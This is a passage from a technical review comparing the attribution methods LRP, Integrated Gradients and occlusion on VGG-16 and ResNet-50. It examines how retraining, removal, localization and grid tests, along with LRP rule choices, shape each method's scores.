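LRP usually starts from the raw score, while occlusion can use whichever output the test records. A test that records the probability can therefore favour occlusion just because occlusion was set up to use the probability too. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) reports that heatmaps for the raw score did better than heatmaps for the probability with almost every method, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. But the test recorded the raw score, so the mismatch between that output and the probability heatmaps could explain much of the difference.

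### Retraining the network

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train new networks on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image, then trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the heatmap scores. They tested 18 kinds of heatmap on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets, and averaged each result over five networks.

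IG has done poorly in retraining tests. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on Birdsnap, a collection of 500 kinds of birds. Removing the pixels that IG ranked highest left the birds' main features visible, and Grad-CAM did much better. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy under IG did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. This is only indirect evidence about ImageNet photographs. A retrained network can probably work around scattered gaps easily, because the neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. Selecting scattered pixels can therefore help IG when the network stays fixed but hurt it after retraining.

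However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. If a classifier recognises locomotives only by the rails, a faithful heatmap marks the rails. After the experimenter removes them, a new network can learn to recognise the locomotives themselves, so accuracy barely changes and the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels contain, which may have little to do with the original network's decisions.

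The holes can also reveal the answer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, pointed out that a retrained network can use the positions of missing pixels as clues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. If a good heatmap removes the object, the hole still shows which side it was on. They separated this effect with an identity from information theory:

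$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $x'$ the image after filling, $M$ the mask of removed pixels, and $I$ the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the holes. The last term is the information the mask would add to what the filled image already gives. If the holes are plainly visible, the last term is zero and doesn't offset the class information that leaks through their shape.

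Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), disguises removed pixels by interpolating each one from its neighbours and adding a little noise. They found that this fill-in let them skip retraining without much change in the results, which cut computation by up to 99%. Plain IG and two smoothed variants also ranked the same whether the most or least important pixels were removed first, unlike in earlier tests. That supports the choice of fill-in but provides little evidence about how IG compares with LRP or occlusion.

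### Training on missing patches

Hesse and colleagues wanted a form of retraining that used less compute and did not depend on the heatmaps. They divided each image into 16 tiles and trained existing networks for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data), blanking out one random tile in half of the images. Because the tile was chosen at random, its position could not reveal the class. They then blanked out one tile at a time in the full ImageNet validation set and measured the fall in the raw class score. The result for each heatmap is the rank correlation between these falls and the total relevance in each tile, where 1 is perfect and 0 is expected by chance.

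The extra training raised accuracy on intact images only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9% on ResNet-50 and from 71.6% to 72.1% on VGG-16. Accuracy with the most damaging tile missing rose much more, from 41.9% to 54.0% on ResNet-50 and from 36.4% to 46.3% on VGG-16. A good part of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the networks' unfamiliarity with blank tiles rather than from the loss of evidence.

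On ResNet-50, they compared this test with the same test on the original network and with ordinary step-by-step removal. Higher is better throughout, but the first column uses a different scale:

| Method | Step-by-step removal | One tile, original network | One tile, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, all-zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| IG, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
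| IG with noise averaging | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |

Grad-CAM lost almost a third of its single-tile score when the network was trained to handle blank tiles, and IG with a uniform baseline overtook it. Plain IG lost very little. Noise averaging improved IG in step-by-step removal but severely worsened it in the single-tile tests. The all-zero baseline did worse than the uniform one even though the test filled tiles with zeros, so matching the baseline to the fill value does not necessarily help IG the way it helped Shapley values.

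How negative relevance was treated had a similar effect. Ignoring the signs of the IG scores raised the step-by-step result from 0.162 to 0.264 but lowered the single-tile result after extra training from 0.196 to 0.111. Keeping or ignoring the signs can therefore reverse a study's conclusion, so a description of the method as "IG" is incomplete unless it specifies which was done.

The single-tile ranking barely changed when Hesse and colleagues filled in tiles with random values or blur instead of zeros. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. But the test is less informative about fine detail, since most methods scored between 0 and 0.06 with 64 tiles instead of 16. The extra training also changes the network slightly. Its probabilities for the correct class differed from the original network's by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16,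 compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16.

### When the test repeats the method

Hesse and colleagues did not run LRP or occlusion on these networks, and there would have been little point in running occlusion. If the patches match the tiles and the fill-in and output are the same, an occlusion heatmap consists of the same numbers that the test measures. Its correlation would therefore be 1 on any network, however much the blank tiles distorted the network's output.

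This circularity has affected the evaluation of other methods. As Hesse and colleagues describe, the Grad-CAM paper judged the method's faithfulness by how well Grad-CAM heatmaps correlated with occlusion maps. This test assumes that occlusion is right, so it cannot show that another method is more faithful than occlusion.

Occlusion's advantage can disappear quickly when a test removes several pieces together. In the invented dog detector, one-pixel occlusion gives the nose 0.2 and everything else 0, although covering both ears lowers the probability by 0.6. A heatmap that divides the ears' joint effect equally would give each ear 0.3, the nose 0.2 and the background 0. The table shows how well each heatmap's totals correlate with the actual drop in probability over all sets of one, two or three removed pixels. This correlation is the version of Sensitivity-n that Schulz and colleagues used.

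| Heatmap | 1 pixel removed | 2 pixels removed | 3 pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel occlusion | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Joint effect shared equally | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Neither heatmap is wrong, but a researcher who tested only single removals would call occlusion perfect and the other useless.

### Choosing settings to suit a method

Because many settings are defensible, a researcher could look for the ones that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treated this as an optimization problem. They searched 18 combinations of settings common in the literature (three tile sizes, three fill-ins, and heatmaps with or without rescaling) for those that most favoured a chosen method over the others.

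On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing the fill-in from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last to first among three methods. Its score improved from 25.19 to 19.31 (lower is better), while the plain gradient's worsened from 20.23 to 22.96. The score for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, worsened from 23.94 to 24.87. Both fill-ins are common in published work.

Their ImageNet experiment is closer to this comparison, but it used ResNet-18 and only 100 images, and included neither IG nor occlusion. The plain gradient scored best in the default settings and in all three sets of settings chosen to favour one method, although changing the settings could shrink its lead over LRP from 4.7 to 0.7 points. Across all 18 combinations of settings, however, LRP had the best average rank and the plain gradient the worst, so the order must have changed in some of them.

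Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend averaging ranks over all reasonable settings, so that a method has to do well in many tests. This makes it harder to select a flattering result, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. Averaging also would not remove a bias that all the settings share. Nobody has yet published such an average for LRP, IG and occlusion on VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

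### Can scores on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 be compared?

Ordinary removal scores are poor evidence of whether a method works better on one network than on another. Doubling all of a network's raw scores would not change the label it chooses for any image, but it would move its probabilities towards 0 or 1 and so change its deletion scores. Even networks with the same architecture can respond differently to removal. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, the more elaborately trained of two ResNet-50s still recognised images confidently after average-coloured patches had replaced much of the picture, while the standard one did not.

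Suppose random removal gives an area of 0.2 on one network and 0.5 on another, while a method's most-relevant-first order gives 0.15 and 0.30. The method's raw deletion score is lower, and therefore better, on the first network. But its improvement over random removal is 0.05 on the first network, which is 25% of the largest possible improvement, and 0.20 on the second, which is 40%. After this normalization, the method looks better on the second network.

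The rescaling that Schulz and colleagues used makes both networks' curves start near 1 and end near 0, but it doesn't change their shape in between. A fuller normalization would place each score between that of a random order and that of the best possible order. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) recommend both as reference points in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Finding the best order exactly is impractical, because even 16 tiles can be removed in about 21 trillion orders. One could instead repeatedly remove whichever tile lowers the output most, retesting the remaining tiles each time. But that amounts to running occlusion again after every removal, and Arras and colleagues note that the best order is itself related to occlusion, so the normalization would bring back some of the circularity.

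Rank correlations avoid the problem of scale, since doubling the raw scores leaves the ranking of the tiles unchanged. By this measure, Hesse and colleagues found that heatmap methods generally did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. The methods also did worse as ResNets became deeper, and better when batch normalization was removed. Hesse and colleagues did not test LRP on either network, but if most methods do worse on ResNet-50, part of the decline that Samek and colleagues saw in LRP may be due to the network rather than to LRP.

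## How LRP's rules and the structure of ResNet-50 affect its results

LRP itself may also account for part of the decline, depending on which version is used. With five rules to choose from at each layer, the 16 convolutional and fully connected layers of VGG-16 allow about 150 billion combinations, before counting different values of gamma and epsilon. A benchmark tests only one or a few of these combinations, and the others could score quite differently.

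### What each rule does

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use a small network that is helpful for comparing the rules:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ 6x_2 - 5x_1)$$

At $(1, 1)$ both hidden neurons have an activation of 1, so the output is 2 and each neuron receives a relevance of 1. In the first neuron, $x_1$ contributes +2 and $x_2$ contributes −1. In the second, $x_1$ contributes −5 and $x_2$ contributes +6.

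- **LRP-0** shares relevance in proportion to these contributions. The first neuron passes down 2 and −1, the second −5 and 6.
- **LRP-epsilon** with epsilon 0.25 raises each denominator from 1 to 1.25, which shrinks every share by 20%.
- **LRP-gamma** with gamma 0.25 counts the positive contributions as 2.5 and 7.5. The denominators become 1.5 and 2.5.
- **Alpha-beta** divides alpha times the relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts beta times the relevance from the negative ones. With alpha 2 and beta 1, the first neuron passes down 2 and −1, and the second −1 and 2.
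- **The flat rule** ignores weights and activations and gives every input an equal share.

| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −3 | 5 |
| LRP-epsilon, epsilon 0.25 | −2.4 | 4 |
| LRP-gamma, gamma 0.25 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 |

Setting $x_1$ to zero raises the output from 2 to 6, so $x_1$ counted against the class. The first three rules give it negative relevance, but the other three give it positive relevance. The choice of rule can therefore change the sign of a pixel's relevance as well as its size.

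The pixels need separate treatment because a pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing under LRP-0, however much the network relies on its being dark. The pixel-layer rule replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with

$$q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} - l_i \max(0, w_{ij}) - h_i \min(0, w_{ij})$$

where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values that the pixel can take. If the weight is positive, $q_{ij}$ measures how far the pixel lies above its minimum. If the weight is negative, it measures how far the pixel lies below its maximum. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance through a filter that responds to darkness. Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in the Berlin master's thesis *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, applied LRP-0 to every layer of VGG-16 and then changed only the pixel layer to this rule. The change removed much of the noise from the heatmap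 of the tutorial's castle.

### Composites against single rules

A composite applies different LRP rules at different depths of the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a composite that had become common. This composite uses LRP-epsilon with a very small epsilon in the fully connected layers, where the network separates the classes, and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, where LRP-0 would produce noise. The first layer uses the flat rule or the pixel-layer rule.

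Using the flat rule in more layers makes the heatmap coarser. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the heatmap from a composite with the flat rule in the first three convolutional layers still showed the pattern of the cat's fur. With the flat rule in all the convolutional and pooling layers, the heatmap showed only the general area of the cat. LRP can therefore be nearly as coarse as occlusion, and the fine detail in the heatmaps by Samek and colleagues came partly from their choice of rules.

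Kohlbrenner and colleagues wrote that this practice had emerged from looking at heatmaps, without measurements to support it. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{\text{image area}}{\text{box area}}$$

The weighted score $\mu_w$ gives small objects more influence. Both scores assume that the network relies mainly on the object. The researchers checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and covering the object lowered the class score more. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC. Higher is better throughout:

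| Rules | CaffeNet, $\mu_w$ | VGG-16, $\mu_w$ | VGG-16, $\mu$ | VGG-16, $\mu$ for small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2 and beta 1, flat first layer | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Composite, alpha 1 and beta 0 | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| Alpha 2 and beta 1 everywhere | 1.843 | 1.702 | 0.706 | 0.332 |
| Alpha 1 and beta 0 everywhere | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
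| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Equal relevance for all pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

(Small objects fill at most a quarter of the image. The published results list alpha 2 twice for VGG-16, with weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702. The higher score probably belongs to a composite, so the table uses the lower one.)

LRP-0 beat both alpha-beta rules on CaffeNet but came last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attributed the VGG-16 result to that network's greater depth, which makes gradients noisier. The alpha-beta rules are also at a disadvantage on the PASCAL images, which often contain several classes, because these rules tend to highlight every object.

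The researchers concluded that composites clearly outperform single rules. This is true of the weighted scores and of small objects, but in the unweighted scores on VGG-16, the composite with alpha 1 and beta 0 did slightly worse than the same rule used in every layer. The study did not include IG, occlusion or ResNet-50, and several of its researchers, including Samek and Binder, had helped develop LRP. Its scores measure whether relevance falls on the object, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

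### Tuning LRP on pixel-flipping

Bermúdez Schettino searched for the best settings using pixel-flipping itself. The main search kept the layout of Montavon's tutorial and tried 16 values each of gamma and epsilon between 0 and 1, for 256 combinations. The test removed 8×8 patches from 50 images, all of axolotls, and filled the gaps by inpainting.

The best gamma was 0.27 when the most relevant patches were removed first and 0.14 when the least relevant were removed first. The tutorial's gamma of 0.25 is close to 0.27, the best value for the test that Samek and colleagues later used. The best epsilon was 1.0 in both cases, but this was the largest value in the search, so a larger one might have done better.

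A second composite used only LRP-gamma above the pixel layer, with gamma falling from 0.5 in the lower layers to 0 at the top. After tuning, its area under the most-relevant-first curve was 251, compared with 243 for the tutorial's layout (lower is better). Its area under the least-relevant-first curve was 605, compared with 629 (higher is better). The tuned heatmaps looked almost the same, and Bermúdez Schettino concluded that no single setting is best for every purpose. Montavon supervised the thesis. The search covered only one class of animal, so it can't establish the best settings for ImageNet as a whole.

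The thesis also shows that two programs can use the same rule name and epsilon value but apply different rules. The tutorial multiplies epsilon by the typical size of a layer's summed inputs before adding it to the denominator, whereas the software package Zennit adds epsilon directly. If the typical size is 20, an epsilon of 0.25 adds 5 to the denominator in the tutorial and only 0.25 in Zennit. Without any such stabilizing term, some of the thesis's heatmaps contained patches whose relevance was several orders of magnitude too large.

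### Why ResNet-50 is harder

Samek and colleagues named VGG-16's pooling layers as a reason LRP worked better on that network. The explanations involving skip connections and batch normalization come from other work.

The pooling explanation is plausible because ResNet-50 shrinks its grid differently from VGG-16. In VGG-16, treating max-pooling as average pooling lets all four positions in a 2×2 square receive relevance. Some of ResNet-50's skip connections instead use a 1×1 filter that moves two positions at a time, so it reads only one position in four, and the other three receive no relevance through that connection. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* attributes visible artifacts in ResNet heatmaps mostly to this downsampling step.

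Batch normalization causes a different problem. After training, it subtracts a stored average from each channel, divides by a stored spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose two inputs to a convolution contribute +3 and −1, the stored average is 1 and the spread is 0.5, with no further scaling or shift. The result is $(2 - 1)/0.5 = 2$. Canonization merges this step into the convolution, here by doubling its weights and giving it a bias of −2. The contributions become +6 and −2, and adding the bias still gives 2.

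If the relevance at this point is 2, LRP-0 on the merged layer passes down 6 and −2, and the bias absorbs the remaining −2. Software that leaves batch normalization in place and passes relevance through it unchanged would send down 3 and −1. The two networks make identical predictions, but LRP explains them differently. IG and occlusion avoid this problem because they depend only on the function that the network computes.

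Bermúdez Schettino found no formal definition of the form that canonization should produce, but describes it as alternating linear or convolutional layers, ReLUs and pooling layers. The standard VGG-16 already has this form, but the version with batch normalization does not. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), which introduced Zennit, uses the version with batch normalization in its examples. Results labelled "VGG-16" may therefore depend on canonization too.

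Merging batch normalization doesn't settle what to do at a skip connection. Suppose the skip connection delivers a value of 4 and the block of layers delivers −1. Their sum is 3, and the relevance to divide is also 3. Several methods of splitting it are possible:

| Method of splitting | To the skip connection | To the block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, by signed value | 4 | −1 |
| Positive contributions only | 3 | 0 |
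| Equal halves | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| By absolute value | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Everything to the block | 0 | 3 |

All five conserve the total, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Only LRP-0 shows that the block lowered the result, but it becomes unstable when the two values nearly cancel. With values of 4 and −3.9, it would split a relevance of 1 into 40 and −39. ResNet-50 has 16 such junctions, and extreme values at one pass on to the next. Splitting by absolute value would give about 0.51 and 0.49, which is stable but counts the block's negative contribution as positive.

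These cancellations may help explain why *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* reported overflow with LRP-epsilon on ResNet-50. The paper's formula may have made the overflow worse, since it adds a positive epsilon even when the sum in the denominator is negative. If the sum is −0.24 and epsilon is 0.25, the denominator becomes 0.01 and the shares become very large. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' formula gives epsilon the same sign as the sum, so the denominator would be −0.49. The difference matters less in VGG-16's hidden layers, where a ReLU follows each sum and negative sums receive no relevance. In ResNet-50, the last convolution of each block has no ReLU before the addition, so its negative sums can receive relevance.

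### Proposed repairs

Otsuki and colleagues split relevance by absolute value at every skip connection, pass it unchanged through batch normalization and use the alpha-1-beta-0 rule everywhere else. On 100 images, the relevance of the pixels added up exactly to the network's output. Their version far outscored IG and conventional LRP in the removal tests on ResNet-50, but their own comparisons suggest that the method of splitting was not the main reason:

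| Split | Relevance through unchanged skip connections? | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | No | 0.510 |
| Equal halves | Yes | 0.517 |
| By absolute value | No | 0.510 |
| By absolute value | Yes | 0.545 |

("Unchanged" skip connections carry their input forward as it is. The others apply a convolution to make its size match the block's output.)

The best and worst versions differ by only 0.035. Rounding the heatmap seems to explain only about a quarter of the lead over conventional LRP, so most of it must come from something else, possibly the rule in the other layers, which is the one Sixt and colleagues objected to.

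Vukadin and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses of the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. Their version, absLRP, still passes relevance only along positive contributions, but divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's whole sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,\ x_i w_{ij})}{\left|\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\right| + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

In the small network, this gives $x_1$ a relevance of 2 and $x_2$ a relevance of 6, so the larger contribution in the second neuron now counts for more. But $x_1$ still has positive relevance even though removing it raises the output, and the total relevance is 8, while the output is 2.

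To make the heatmap depend more on the class, absLRP starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and a small negative relevance for each of the others. Contrastive LRP, an earlier method, is the source of this idea. Vukadin and colleagues compared both with IG using ROAD, the removal test by Rong and colleagues. They also included the method from *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019), another LRP variant. The table shows the score when the least relevant pixels go first minus the score when the most relevant go first, so higher is better:

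| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.561 | 0.616 |
| *Relative Attributing Propagation* | 0.554 | 0.269 |
| IG | 0.367 | 0.321 |

All three LRP variants far outperformed IG on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, two of them kept or increased their lead, while the third fell behind IG. This is some of the clearest evidence that LRP's difficulty with ResNet-50 depends on which variant is used. Vukadin and colleagues did not test occlusion or the tutorial's composite, so their result can't be compared directly with Samek and colleagues' result.

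The VGG-16 results also include two LRP rules, each used alone. By the same calculation, the rule with alpha 1 and beta 0 scored 0.563, while LRP-epsilon scored 0.378, almost the same as IG. Someone who tested only LRP-epsilon would have found no clear difference between LRP and IG.

Vukadin and colleagues also proposed a metric that multiplies a score for local consistency by a score for how well a method separates classes in a mosaic of four images. On ResNet-50, absLRP scored 0.272, contrastive LRP 0.283 and IG 0.015, and the difference between the two LRP versions was not statistically significant. On VGG-16, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule scored 0.001 because it hardly separated the classes. The ROAD results are better evidence for comparing absLRP with IG, since Vukadin and colleagues did not design that test or its scale to suit their method.

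*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* drops the division by the neuron's sum, which prevents overflow. Unlike LRP-0's scores, however, its scores don't reduce to gradient times input. Every activation along a path multiplies the relevance, so strongly active neurons dominate. At skip connections, the method rescales the relevance from each branch before adding the two, because otherwise one branch can overwhelm the other.

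To test this method, the researchers kept only the pixels with the largest absolute relevance and measured the network's accuracy on 2,000 images. The method beat two alpha-beta rules on ResNet-50, but one of those rules was a weak competitor because it split each neuron's relevance equally between the positive and negative contributions, so an input that lowered the neuron's activation still received positive relevance. The researchers did not compare the method with IG or occlusion.

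Work on LRP rules has since extended to newer networks. *HiLRP* (2026) tested its method on ten networks. Most are vision transformers, and only two, including ResNet-50, are purely convolutional. It reports both the total relevance at the input and a localization score, which is sensible because a method can conserve relevance and still assign it to the wrong part of the image.

### Did the other methods get the same chance?

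LRP's flexibility can make comparisons unfair. If a researcher tries many rules, keeps the one with the best pixel-flipping score and then uses pixel-flipping to compare it with standard IG, LRP has an advantage. If the search and the final comparison use the same images, some of LRP's score will also come from luck.

Samek and colleagues do not appear to have chosen LRP's rules by optimizing pixel-flipping scores, and nobody else did either if Kohlbrenner and colleagues are right that the practice of mixing rules grew out of visual inspection. Even so, the tutorial's gamma was nearly optimal for pixel-flipping on VGG-16, and the IG and occlusion settings may not have had that advantage.

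Other studies have varied the settings of some of the methods:

| Study | LRP | IG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Single rules and composites | – | – |
| Bermúdez Schettino | 256 settings for each of two composites | – | – |
| Schulz and colleagues | Two rules on VGG-16 | One version | Two patch sizes |
| Hesse and colleagues | – | Baselines, noise and signs | – |

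Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, came closer to treating LRP and IG equally. They tested several LRP configurations and smoothed the IG heatmaps, which considerably improved IG's localization on some networks. LRP could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules, and its results were sensitive to the architecture and to how the model was written. This evidence is indirect because their main networks were VGG-19 and ResNet-152, but it suggests that tuning can improve both methods.

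No study in this comparison searched the settings of all three methods on VGG-16 or ResNet-50. A fair comparison would tune LRP's rules, IG's baseline and number of steps, and occlusion's patch size on one set of images, then test the methods on another. The final test should also use a different tile size and fill-in from the search. Otherwise, the search would probably favour occlusion patches that match the tiles in the final test.

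Computing time does not justify tuning only LRP. In the thesis, producing the LRP heatmaps took about 4 seconds and pixel-flipping took about 5 minutes. At the relative speeds that Samek and colleagues measured on VGG-16, IG heatmaps would take a little over 2 minutes and occlusion heatmaps nearly 6. A search of the same size would therefore take about 1.5 times as long for IG as for LRP, and about twice as long for occlusion.

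## Tests where the right answer is known or assumed

Localization tests check whether relevance falls in the right place, usually without removing anything from the image. Some researchers take the right place to be the object people have marked in a photograph, assuming that the network uses that object. Others build the images or the network so that they know which regions can affect the output.

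### Boxes and masks around the object

Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 ImageNet images in which the box around the object covers less than a third of the picture. For a box of $n$ pixels, they calculated what share of the $n$ pixels with the highest relevance lay inside the box.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, alpha 0 and epsilon 5 | 0.441 | not run |
| LRP, alpha 1 and beta 0 | 0.397 | not run |
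| IG | 0.396 | 0.372 |
| Plain gradient, without sign | 0.393 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion, 14×14 patches | 0.358 | 0.341 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 patches | 0.312 | 0.296 |
| Plain gradient, with sign | 0.276 | 0.259 |
| Random heatmap | 0.167 | 0.167 |

LRP ranked first on VGG-16, but with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule it led IG by only 0.001. Schulz and colleagues had added the other LRP rule because it did better on this test, so its score of 0.441 partly reflects that choice. IG scored only slightly higher than the plain gradient when the gradient's signs were ignored.

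The signed gradient did no better than a random order in the same researchers' removal test, yet it scored well above chance here, probably because large gradients, both positive and negative, cluster on the object. A heatmap can therefore highlight the object without ranking its pixels in a useful order.

Schulz and colleagues also tried dividing the relevance inside the box by the relevance in the whole image. They rejected this measure because a few extreme pixels could dominate the sum, which made the plain gradient score best on ResNet-50.

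The pointing game uses even less of the heatmap. It takes only the pixel with the highest relevance and counts a hit if that pixel lies on the object. Li and colleagues used it to test several methods, including IG and occlusion but not LRP, with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on photographs from COCO and PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM and RISE did best. IG and occlusion did slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to noisy heatmaps.

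Li and colleagues then took all pixels with more than half the maximum relevance and measured what share of them lay on the object. Occlusion's score dropped more under this measure than the scores of methods that work backwards through the network. They attributed this drop to out-of-distribution inputs, but the cause may be simpler. A patch that overlaps the object's edge gives the same relevance to pixels on both sides, so some of the relevance falls on the background.

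*Playing the network backward* (2026) supplies pointing-game results for LRP on both networks. The last two columns show what happened after the researchers averaged each heatmap over squares of 16×16 pixels:

| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16, averaged | ResNet-50, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| LRP-gamma | 0.692 | 0.842 | 0.908 | 0.958 |
| Plain gradient | 0.738 | 0.556 | 0.812 | 0.630 |

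On VGG-16, LRP-gamma did worse than the plain gradient until averaging removed its isolated peaks. LRP-gamma did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, unlike in the pixel-flipping test by Samek and colleagues, where LRP did worse on ResNet-50.

Averaging also makes comparisons between coarse and fine heatmaps fairer. The software in this study counts a hit if any pixel tied for the maximum lies on the object. An occlusion heatmap may have hundreds of tied pixels, each a chance to score a hit, while an IG heatmap usually has only one maximum pixel.

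### Why a truthful heatmap can fail

These tests assume that the network relies on the object. If it recognised locomotives mainly by the rails, an accurate heatmap that put 60% of its relevance on the rails would score only 40%, while an inaccurate one that put all of its relevance on the locomotive would score 100%.

Real classifiers do rely on the background. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and that saw a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. It also notes that always pointing at the centre of the picture, which doesn't require a network, does well in the pointing game because photographers tend to put the object there.

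A good average score is some evidence that a heatmap is not arbitrary. But the gap between IG's 0.396 and occlusion's 0.358 on VGG-16 can't show which method describes the network more accurately.

### Grids of several images

A grid test joins images of different classes into one picture and produces a heatmap for one of the classes. The relevance should fall on the tile that shows that class. The score for tile $i$ is its share of all positive relevance:

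$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{tile } i} \max(0, R_p)}{\sum_{p} \max(0, R_p)}$$

Rao and colleagues made 2×2 grids from ImageNet images that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A heatmap with evenly spread relevance would score 0.25. They tested 2,000 heatmaps per method, mainly on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, so the results are indirect evidence about VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

LRP did best and localized well on both networks. IG scored close to chance because its positive relevance was almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. Occlusion with 16×16 patches was less consistent. On VGG-19, it found the right tile in about half of the grids but gave noisy heatmaps for the rest.

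IG's low score has a lot to do with how the test treats noise. Suppose the four pixels in the correct tile have relevances of +5, −3, +4 and −2, and the four in the wrong tile have +4, −5, +3 and −4. The positive relevances add up to 9 and 7, so the correct tile gets $9/16 = 0.56$, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Averaging within each tile before applying the formula would give +1 for the correct tile and −0.5 for the wrong one, and the score would be 1.

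Rao and colleagues did something similar by blurring the IG heatmaps. On VGG-19, IG's score rose as they widened the blur, and with the widest blur it beat Grad-CAM. Blurring also raised IG's score on ResNet-18. The pixel-flipping results left open whether IG picks the wrong regions or is only too noisy at a fine scale. Here, most of the problem was noise, at least for choosing between whole tiles.

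Blurring also improved gradient times input on VGG-19, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-19 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes the signs of individual contributions almost random by centring the values around zero. Because LRP-0 amounts to gradient times input, this effect may be another reason why LRP-0 has to be combined with other rules on ResNet-50.

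LRP's success also depended on its rules. The main version used LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and passed relevance only along positive contributions in most of the convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues took this combination from *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021), which introduced a similar test with mosaics of images and included VGG-16. When they used LRP-gamma in the convolutional layers instead, localization was poor with a gamma of 0.01 or less and good with 0.1 and 0.25.

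Their explanation makes the result less impressive. Near the top of the network, LRP-epsilon already gives the correct tile mostly positive relevance and the other tiles more negative relevance. Positive-only rules preserve those signs down to the pixels but ignore the negative contributions in the layers between, so the heatmap can mark the right tile and still leave out much of the computation.

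This also fits what Sixt and colleagues found with mixed rules on VGG-16. Changes at the top of the network mainly affected the strength of whole areas, which is the finest level of detail a grid test measures.

### Cutting off the other tiles

Even in ordinary grids, tiles other than the one showing the target class can affect that class's score. In one grid made by Rao and colleagues, two tiles showed dogs of different breeds, and the features of one dog influenced the score for the other. Relevance on the other dog would then be accurate, though the test would count it as an error. ImageNet networks also learn from pictures with a single label, so a grid of four classes is out of distribution for them.

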